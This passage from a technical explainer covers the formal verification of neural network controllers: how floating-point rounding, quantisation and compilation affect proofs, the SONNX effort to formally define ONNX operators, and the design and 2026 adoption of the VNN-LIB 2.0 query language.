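These results come from deliberate searches and specially built networks. They prove that verified networks can fail when they run, but they don't show how often an ordinary controller would. George and colleagues cite 2025 work by Szász and others, which argues that soundness for a real-valued network doesn't automatically carry over to the floating-point network in use. On some benchmarks from the verification competition, rounding has also led verifiers to find counterexamples that don't exist in the floating-point network.

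Besides order, the causes that Cordeiro and colleagues list include parallel execution, mathematical libraries that round incorrectly, and software that chooses between several convolution algorithms while it runs. Another cause is the way programs calculate softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. For inputs of 1000 and 999, both exponentials are too large for a 32-bit number, so the calculation fails. Programs therefore subtract the largest input first, which leaves 0 and −1 and gives the correct probabilities of about 73% and 27%. On real numbers the subtraction doesn't change the result, so a mathematical definition of softmax can omit it.

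Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 2.9% difference in accuracy when researchers repeated the same training run on different platforms, and a 6% difference across a whole image recognition pipeline. The first figure includes the effects of training and the second includes camera noise, so neither measures how much the output of one finished network varies.

### What verifiers do about rounding

Most verifiers, including Marabou and α,β-CROWN, still analyse the network over real numbers. The user has to allow for rounding separately.

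One way is to prove a slightly stronger property. The car needs an error below 1.25, so the team could use Marabou to prove a limit of 1.24 and reserve 0.01 for rounding. To check whether 0.01 is enough, the team needs to bound the rounding error. If a node adds n products whose absolute values sum to S, a standard bound for 32-bit arithmetic is roughly n × S × 6 × 10⁻⁸. With 1,000 products and S = 100, the error is at most about 0.006.

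This bound holds for every order of addition, so it would still hold after many software updates. But it covers only one node. Later weights can enlarge errors from earlier layers, so the team has to extend the bound to the whole network. Scaling the inputs also adds rounding error, and some fast convolution algorithms change more than the order of addition. With 16-bit numbers, the rounding error per operation is about 8,000 times larger, and a margin of 0.01 would be useless here.

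Another approach is to verify the actual code with a general software verifier, such as CBMC or ESBMC. This would settle the order of addition because the code specifies it. Cordeiro and colleagues report that neural network code is hard to verify with these tools because of its size and complexity, and that automated testing is more effective at present, although testing can't prove that no failure exists.

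George and colleagues' own system, TorchLean, keeps the network inside the proof assistant Lean and deals with rounding there. The user defines a network once and can interpret that definition over real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals, so users can specify which arithmetic a proof covers. The proof doesn't cover the code that runs on graphics processors, so users who need the speed of those processors have to trust that code. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users specify the kind of number in a query, but the verifier has to support it.

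### Quantised and compiled networks

Small devices often run a quantised network, which uses integers, usually 8-bit, instead of floating-point numbers. This example uses 4 bits for simplicity. Suppose retraining has changed the last weight of the toy network to −0.76. The property y < x + 0.25 still holds for every x from −1 to 1, because at x = −1 the output is −0.76 and the limit is −0.75. Quantisation then rounds each weight to a multiple of 0.25, which 4 bits can store for values from −2 to 1.75. The last weight becomes −0.75, so the output at x = −1 equals the limit and the property fails.

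If the engineer quantises the network after verification, the original ONNX file stays on disk with the same hash, so Vehicle would still accept the proof even though the car no longer runs that network. ONNX can store integer weights, so it is safer to quantise first and verify the resulting ONNX file.

Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no number gets too large, so the verifier can model exactly what the device calculates. But integers need different methods from those in Marabou. Cordeiro and colleagues describe some tools that reason about individual bits and others that use integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For some networks whose weights have only two possible values, verification becomes a problem of pure logic that a standard solver can handle.

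Compiled networks raise a similar problem. *Compiling ONNX Neural Network Models Using MLIR* (2020) presents onnx-mlir, a compiler for ONNX files. If the car contains only the compiled program, the program's hash can't match the ONNX file's. A build record can show which file, compiler and settings produced the program, but the compiler could still have a bug. To apply the verifier's result to the car, someone would have to prove that the compiler preserves the network's meaning, or check the compiler's output each time. Either would need a precise definition of what the ONNX file means.

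### A safety profile for ONNX

A working group within the ONNX community is trying to formally define the operators in part of the format. It formed in 2024 as the ONNX Safety-Related Profile group and is now called SONNX. Its members include Airbus, Thales and the French research organisations ONERA and CEA, according to *Dependable AI* by Critical Software, which is also a member. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) considers using ONNX to describe networks for aircraft and leaves the formal meaning of the operators to this group.

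In the 2026 talk *SONNX*, Jenn says the group wants to meet industrial safety requirements without diverging from the ONNX standard. A separate format would be easier to define, but training frameworks and verifiers already support ONNX.

Two papers from the group were due to appear in 2026. The first defines operators, and its proofs and code are in the repository *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. For each operator, the researchers write a description for human readers, with formulas and examples, and then two formal versions in Why3, a program verification tool that passes proof tasks to automated solvers. The abstract version defines the operator mathematically. The concrete version is a program that handles arrays the way C does. They prove that the program implements the mathematical definition, and Why3 then generates C code from the program.

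The second paper covers whole graphs. According to Critical Software, the paper's high-level definition allows more than one execution order, presumably because ONNX doesn't specify which of two independent nodes runs first. The researchers prove that a concrete implementation is deterministic and agrees with this definition.

The group intends the verified code as a reference for testing faster implementations. Such tests can expose mistakes like a wrong order of steps in `Attention`, but they can't prove that the faster code is correct on every input. A team could also deploy the generated C code. Its loops would fix the order of addition in the source, but the team would still have to trust the C compiler and the processor. The code would also probably be much slower than ONNX Runtime.

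The SONNX definitions could also help with proof certificates. Proving that Marabou's table matches an ONNX file requires defining the function that the file represents. The SONNX definitions are in Why3, so somebody would have to translate them into Imandra or Agda, but this should be a modest task for matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU.

The work is still at an early stage. The repository covers a limited set of operators, and its example network is a logistic regression, far simpler than the car controller. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the group has not announced a release date for the profile. Once released, the profile will also need updates for new opsets, since each major release of ONNX adds one.

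## VNN-LIB 2.0: a formal query language for networks stored in other files

A formal definition of ONNX would settle which function a network file describes. But a verifier also takes a query, which two programs can interpret differently, just as they can a network file. In 2022 Daggitt and colleagues observed that each verifier had its own input format. VNN-LIB is a standard query language meant to replace these formats. Version 2.0, released in December 2025, is the first with a formal semantics.

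A common query language reduces the number of translators needed between front ends and verifiers. Front ends, such as Vehicle, DNNV and CAISAR, turn readable specifications into queries. DNNV's users write properties in a language embedded in Python, and it supported 13 verifiers by 2022. Connecting three front ends to 13 verifiers takes 39 translators if each pair needs its own, but only 16 if every tool reads or writes the same language.

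### Why SMT-LIB is not enough

VNN-LIB is modelled on SMT-LIB, the standard language for general-purpose solvers such as Z3 and cvc5. An SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem. For the toy network, it would list the variables, the weights, the two ReLUs and the bounds on x. The standard defines every symbol in the file, so two solvers that follow it must interpret the file the same way.

A VNN-LIB file contains only the constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, while the network stays in its ONNX file. According to Roy and colleagues, this is deliberate. It lets the verifier work directly on the file that the car runs instead of a re-encoded copy that nobody can execute. Socrates, an older tool, requires users to define the network's structure again in the specification, which creates the kind of copy that Vehicle's developers wanted to avoid.

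The disadvantage is that the meaning of a VNN-LIB query depends on the meaning of an ONNX file. ONNX has no formal semantics, and it keeps changing.

### The faults of version 1.0

To check whether the toy network's output stays below 0.5, a version 1.0 query could contain these lines:

```
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 0.5))
```

Names beginning with X refer to the network's input, and names beginning with Y refer to its output. Roy and colleagues identify four faults in this version.

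**Version 1.0 has no fixed syntax.** Developers wrote their own parsers, which accepted different variants of the language. According to its documentation, *vnnlib*, a Python parser for the old format, accepts a superset of what an example parser by Stanley Bak supported. Specialists also disagree about what version 1.0 allowed. Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0, while Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints. The car's property adds multiples of the inputs to the output, so whether version 1.0 could express it depends on which account is right.

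The earlier version of VNN-LIB covers only one network, with one input and one output. People worked around this and other limits by changing the network. For example, a competition benchmark on power grids includes the sines and cosines needed to check electrical constraints in the network file, because the query language had no trigonometry. Version 2.0 offers only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so this workaround is still needed.

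**It has no types.** A query doesn't specify whether its numbers are real numbers or floating-point numbers.

**It has no semantics.** Nothing defines what a query means mathematically, so nobody can prove that a verifier answers it correctly or that Vehicle's compiler produces the right query.

In earlier years, the verification competition's organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues point out, loosening the constraints changes the problem. One verifier could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct.

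### What a network format has to supply

Roy and colleagues solve the problem of ONNX's missing semantics by not mentioning ONNX in the definition of the query language. They instead list everything that a network format must supply before a query about it can have a meaning. They call such a list, once someone has filled it in, a network theory and write it Ψ (which is unrelated to the network property ψ). For the car's controller, a theory of ONNX would have to supply the following:

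1. **Element types.** The theory lists types such as float32 and int32, and the set of numbers that each represents. It also determines which written constants belong to each type, so that 1.1 can be a float64 but not an int32.
2. **Tensors.** It describes how the format stores an array, and when an array has a given element type and shape.
3. **Models.** It defines what counts as a network and what type each network has. The controller takes an array of two numbers and returns an array of one. The theory also provides names for the results of individual nodes, identifies which results are the final outputs, and determines when two models are isomorphic, which means that they have the same graph but possibly different weights.
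4. **A meaning function.** Given a model and the name of one of its results, this returns the mathematical function that computes the result from the inputs.
5. **Comparison and arithmetic.** It defines ≤, + and the other operations for each element type. Addition in float32 rounds its result, for example, while addition of real numbers doesn't.

The standard then defines the query language once, for an arbitrary Ψ. The typing rules refer to the theory's types, and the semantics refers to its meaning function and arithmetic. If ONNX adds a new floating-point type, the theory has to change, but VNN-LIB stays the same. The definition would also work for other formats, such as PyTorch's own.

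In practice, each ONNX opset would have its own theory. The query doesn't name the opset because the verifier can read it from the ONNX file. Anyone repeating a verification therefore needs to know both the VNN-LIB version and the opset. Roy and colleagues say that people sometimes leave this information out.

The meaning function may be difficult to supply for floating-point networks. It must return exactly one function for each model, but ONNX doesn't specify the order of addition. A float32 theory would have to choose one order, and would then be wrong about software that uses another. Roy and colleagues don't address this. A theory for one version of one runtime would avoid the problem, but the query's answer would then apply only to cars that use that version.

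### The car's property as a query

A version 2.0 query has a line with the version number, then the network declarations, then the assertions. Without the version line, the car's query is:

```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.90625))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.90625))
(assert (or
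  (<= (- (+ Y[0] (* 16.0 X[0])) (* 8.0 X[1])) 2.75)
  (>= (- (+ Y[0] (* 16.0 X[0])) (* 8.0 X[1])) 5.25)))
```

Operators come before their arguments, so the last two lines express y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁, as in the queries that Vehicle generated for Marabou. The language has "or", so one file can replace the two written for Marabou. Every variable must still belong to a network, so Vehicle must still eliminate the user's p₀ and p₁.

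The declaration gives the network a name and a type but doesn't identify a file. The user links `controller` to an ONNX file when calling the verifier. The names X and Y don't have to match any names in that file, so the query remains valid if a new exporter renames the nodes. The verifier matches inputs by order, so if a network had two inputs of the same type and the exporter swapped them, the query would still pass the type check but its constraints would apply to the wrong inputs.

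To find the query's meaning, let N be the function that the theory assigns to the ONNX file. Choosing a value for X determines Y, because Y must equal N(X). The assertions are then either true or false. The whole query means:

there exists X in ℝ² such that 0.09375 ≤ X₀ ≤ 0.90625, 0.09375 ≤ X₁ ≤ 0.90625, and either N(X) + 16X₀ − 8X₁ ≤ 2.75 or N(X) + 16X₀ − 8X₁ ≥ 5.25.

The car's property holds exactly when this statement is false. Any X that makes it true is a counterexample.

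The formal meaning of a query is therefore a function that takes networks and returns true or false. Retraining the controller changes N but not the query. A verifier's counterexample only needs to list the inputs, since anyone can recalculate the outputs. The organisers of the 2026 competition recalculated them and ignored the outputs the tools reported.

### Queries about several networks

Some properties compare two runs of the same network. Monotonicity, for example, requires that x₁ ≤ x₂ imply f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂), so a counterexample consists of two inputs. A developer who trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher" may also want to prove that their outputs never differ by more than some ε.

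In 2022 Daggitt and colleagues proposed an extension to Marabou's query language for such properties. The extension numbers the variables in the order in which the property applies the networks. If a property applied the car's controller twice, the first application would use x₀, x₁ and y₀, and the second would use x₂, x₃ and y₁. They argued that the limitation was only in the query language, because Marabou internally has variables and constraints but no concept of a network. Marabou did not support the extension when they wrote.

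The usual workaround was to merge ONNX files. To check monotonicity, a script could put two copies of the network in a new file, with both sets of inputs and outputs. Roy and colleagues identify two disadvantages. The verifier can't reuse what it derives about one copy for the other. The verified file also differs from the one the car runs, so the script becomes part of the trusted base, and a hash of the merged file doesn't directly identify the deployed one.

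In version 2.0, the user declares the network twice and keeps the one file. For the toy network, the query is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  A real [1,1])
  (declare-output B real [1,1]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  C real [1,1])
  (declare-output D real [1,1]))

(assert (<= A[0,0] C[0,0]))
(assert (> B[0,0] D[0,0]))
```

The toy network returns its input, so B = A and D = C. The assertions then require both A ≤ C and A > C, so the query is unsatisfiable. If retraining changed the last weight from −1 to 1, the network would compute the absolute value of x. The inputs A = −1 and C = 0 would then satisfy the query, because their outputs are 1 and 0.

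The `equal-to` declaration requires f and g to be the same model file. Two files that compute the same function do not qualify. If both inputs have the same bounds, the verifier can work out the range of a hidden node once and use it for both copies. Roy and colleagues expect this kind of sharing to make verification drastically faster, but they don't report measurements.

The declaration `isomorphic-to` is for networks with the same graph but different weights, such as a controller before and after retraining. Suppose a team has proved that the old controller's error stays below 1.24. If a second query shows that the new controller's output always differs from the old one's by less than 0.01, the new controller's error stays below 1.25 and the car proof still applies. The comparison could be worthwhile when the original verification took days and the networks are very similar.

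If the retrained network comes from a newer exporter and declares a different opset, the verifier should report an error, although the standard's developers are discussing how to relax this rule. Isomorphic networks can have different element types, which suits quantised networks, but the language has no conversions between types. A query therefore can't compare an integer output directly with a floating-point one unless it treats both as real numbers.

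The language also lacks operations on whole arrays, so a query that gives a student and a teacher network the same image needs a separate equation for each pixel. One competition benchmark joins an image generator to a second network that estimates the distance to a vehicle in the generated image. Keeping the two networks in separate files would take at least 1,024 equations, because the smallest images are 32 by 32 pixels. Software can easily write these equations, but benchmark designers may still find it more convenient to merge the files.

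Version 2.0 also lets a query constrain an intermediate result in the network. The query must refer to that result by its name in the ONNX file, so renaming nodes can break the query. A new exporter might also give the old name to a different result with the same shape, which the type check would not catch.

### Permission to ignore rounding

The car's query declares its arrays as `real`. If it used `float32`, the verifier would have to account for the rounding in the deployed network, which most verifiers don't do. Roy and colleagues could have declared these verifiers non-compliant, but they considered that equally undesirable. The type `real` explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers, and whoever uses it accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network as executed.

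A real-valued query must use `real` for every array. To define its meaning, Roy and colleagues build a new theory from an existing one. The new theory keeps the network files and checks their shapes, but ignores their element types. Its only element type is the real numbers, and its meaning function interprets each network over them. The rest of the standard already works for any theory, so it needs no changes.

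The type lets anyone who reads the query see that the team has to leave a margin for rounding, which was impossible in version 1.0. It doesn't remove the need for that margin or make the proof about the car any safer.

The 2026 competition had to set its own rounding rule. The organisers ran each reported counterexample in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. The inputs had to satisfy the query exactly, but the outputs could miss a constraint by up to 0.0001. Suppose the query for the car required the expression to be at least 5.25, and ONNX Runtime calculated 5.24995 for the input a tool reported. The tool would get full points, but the organisers wouldn't use its answer to penalise another tool that had answered "unsatisfiable". Ladner and colleagues call this rule a compromise, because answers so close to a limit can depend on details of the software.

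### What the Agda version covers

Roy and colleagues also wrote the standard in Agda, including its syntax, typing rules and semantics. Agda's type checker therefore confirms that the definitions are compatible, such as by checking that every well-typed query has a meaning. A written standard can contain mistakes that readers overlook. For example, the paper's typing rule for isomorphic networks ends with `equal-to` where it should have `isomorphic-to`, probably a misprint.

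The Agda development treats Ψ as a parameter, and Roy and colleagues don't supply a concrete theory for any version of ONNX. So Agda can express what the car's query means for an abstract model format, but not yet for the controller's ONNX file. The ONNX safety profile could eventually provide the missing definitions, and the controller would need only a few of them.

The paper also reports no proofs about existing software. The parser and type checker that most developers will use are in a separate C++ library. As with Vehicle's Haskell compiler, a correct definition in Agda doesn't guarantee that the library follows it.

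The main benefit may be for proofs about compilers. A correctness theorem for Vehicle could state that, for every network, a specification that begins with "for all" holds exactly when the generated queries are all unsatisfiable. Because the theorem would cover every network, nobody would have to copy weights into Agda. It would fill part of the gap left by the existing formalisation of Vehicle, which is also in Agda.

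Some steps in such a proof would hold for any theory, such as replacing two assertions with a single "and", but others need real numbers. For example, Vehicle moves a constant from one side of an inequality to the other to write the car's query. In float32, this can change the answer. When x = 1, 100,000,000 + x ≤ 100,000,000 is true, but x ≤ 0 is false. The theorem would therefore have to be about real-valued queries, unless the compiler avoided such steps. The semantics could also be a starting point for a certificate checker whose theorem is about queries instead of constraint tables.

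### Adoption in 2026

In *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, Daggitt (2025) announced libraries for C++, Python, Julia and Agda, and offered to help developers upgrade their verifiers. He reported that the new parsers were 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers. The VNN-LIB project's Python library can convert a query to the format of earlier competitions. This lets a developer accept many version 2.0 files without changing the verifier itself, but it doesn't enable an old verifier to reason about several networks.

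All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came in both VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tools handled most of the version 2.0 files and fell back to version 1.0 when a file used features they didn't support. A tool's main-track score therefore doesn't show how much of the new language it supports.

Four benchmarks in the extended track are better evidence of adoption, because they were available only in version 2.0. Each had 50 cases, out of 3,618 in the whole competition. Two used the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, one for monotonicity and one for isomorphic networks. The other two covered a non-linear cruise control and a network with several kinds of input. Six of the thirteen tools entered at least one of the four: α,β-CROWN, CORA, n2v, PyRAT, SuperSimple and Vibecheck. Entering a benchmark doesn't mean solving it. SuperSimple, for example, is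 deliberately basic and answers "unknown" whenever its simple bounds are too loose.

PyRAT's developers describe the most specific changes. They added support for several inputs and several networks, using a method that tracks how values in different networks are related. They also say PyRAT accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, which would make it a candidate for queries that use `float32`.

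Other tools have less complete support. Agate's own parser could not read strict inequalities at the time of the competition, so it would have rejected the monotonicity query above. SobolBox reads only version 1.0. Marabou did not enter the competition, so the results don't show whether it can read version 2.0.

The standard makes partial support easier to handle by requiring each compliant verifier to have a `supports` command, which lists the features it can handle, such as several networks or non-linear arithmetic. The VNN-LIB project runs this command on registered verifiers and stores the results in a searchable database. A front end such as Vehicle could use the database to choose a verifier for each query. The competition's organisers plan to move fully to version 2.0 in 2027, so tools would no longer have the old format to fall back on.
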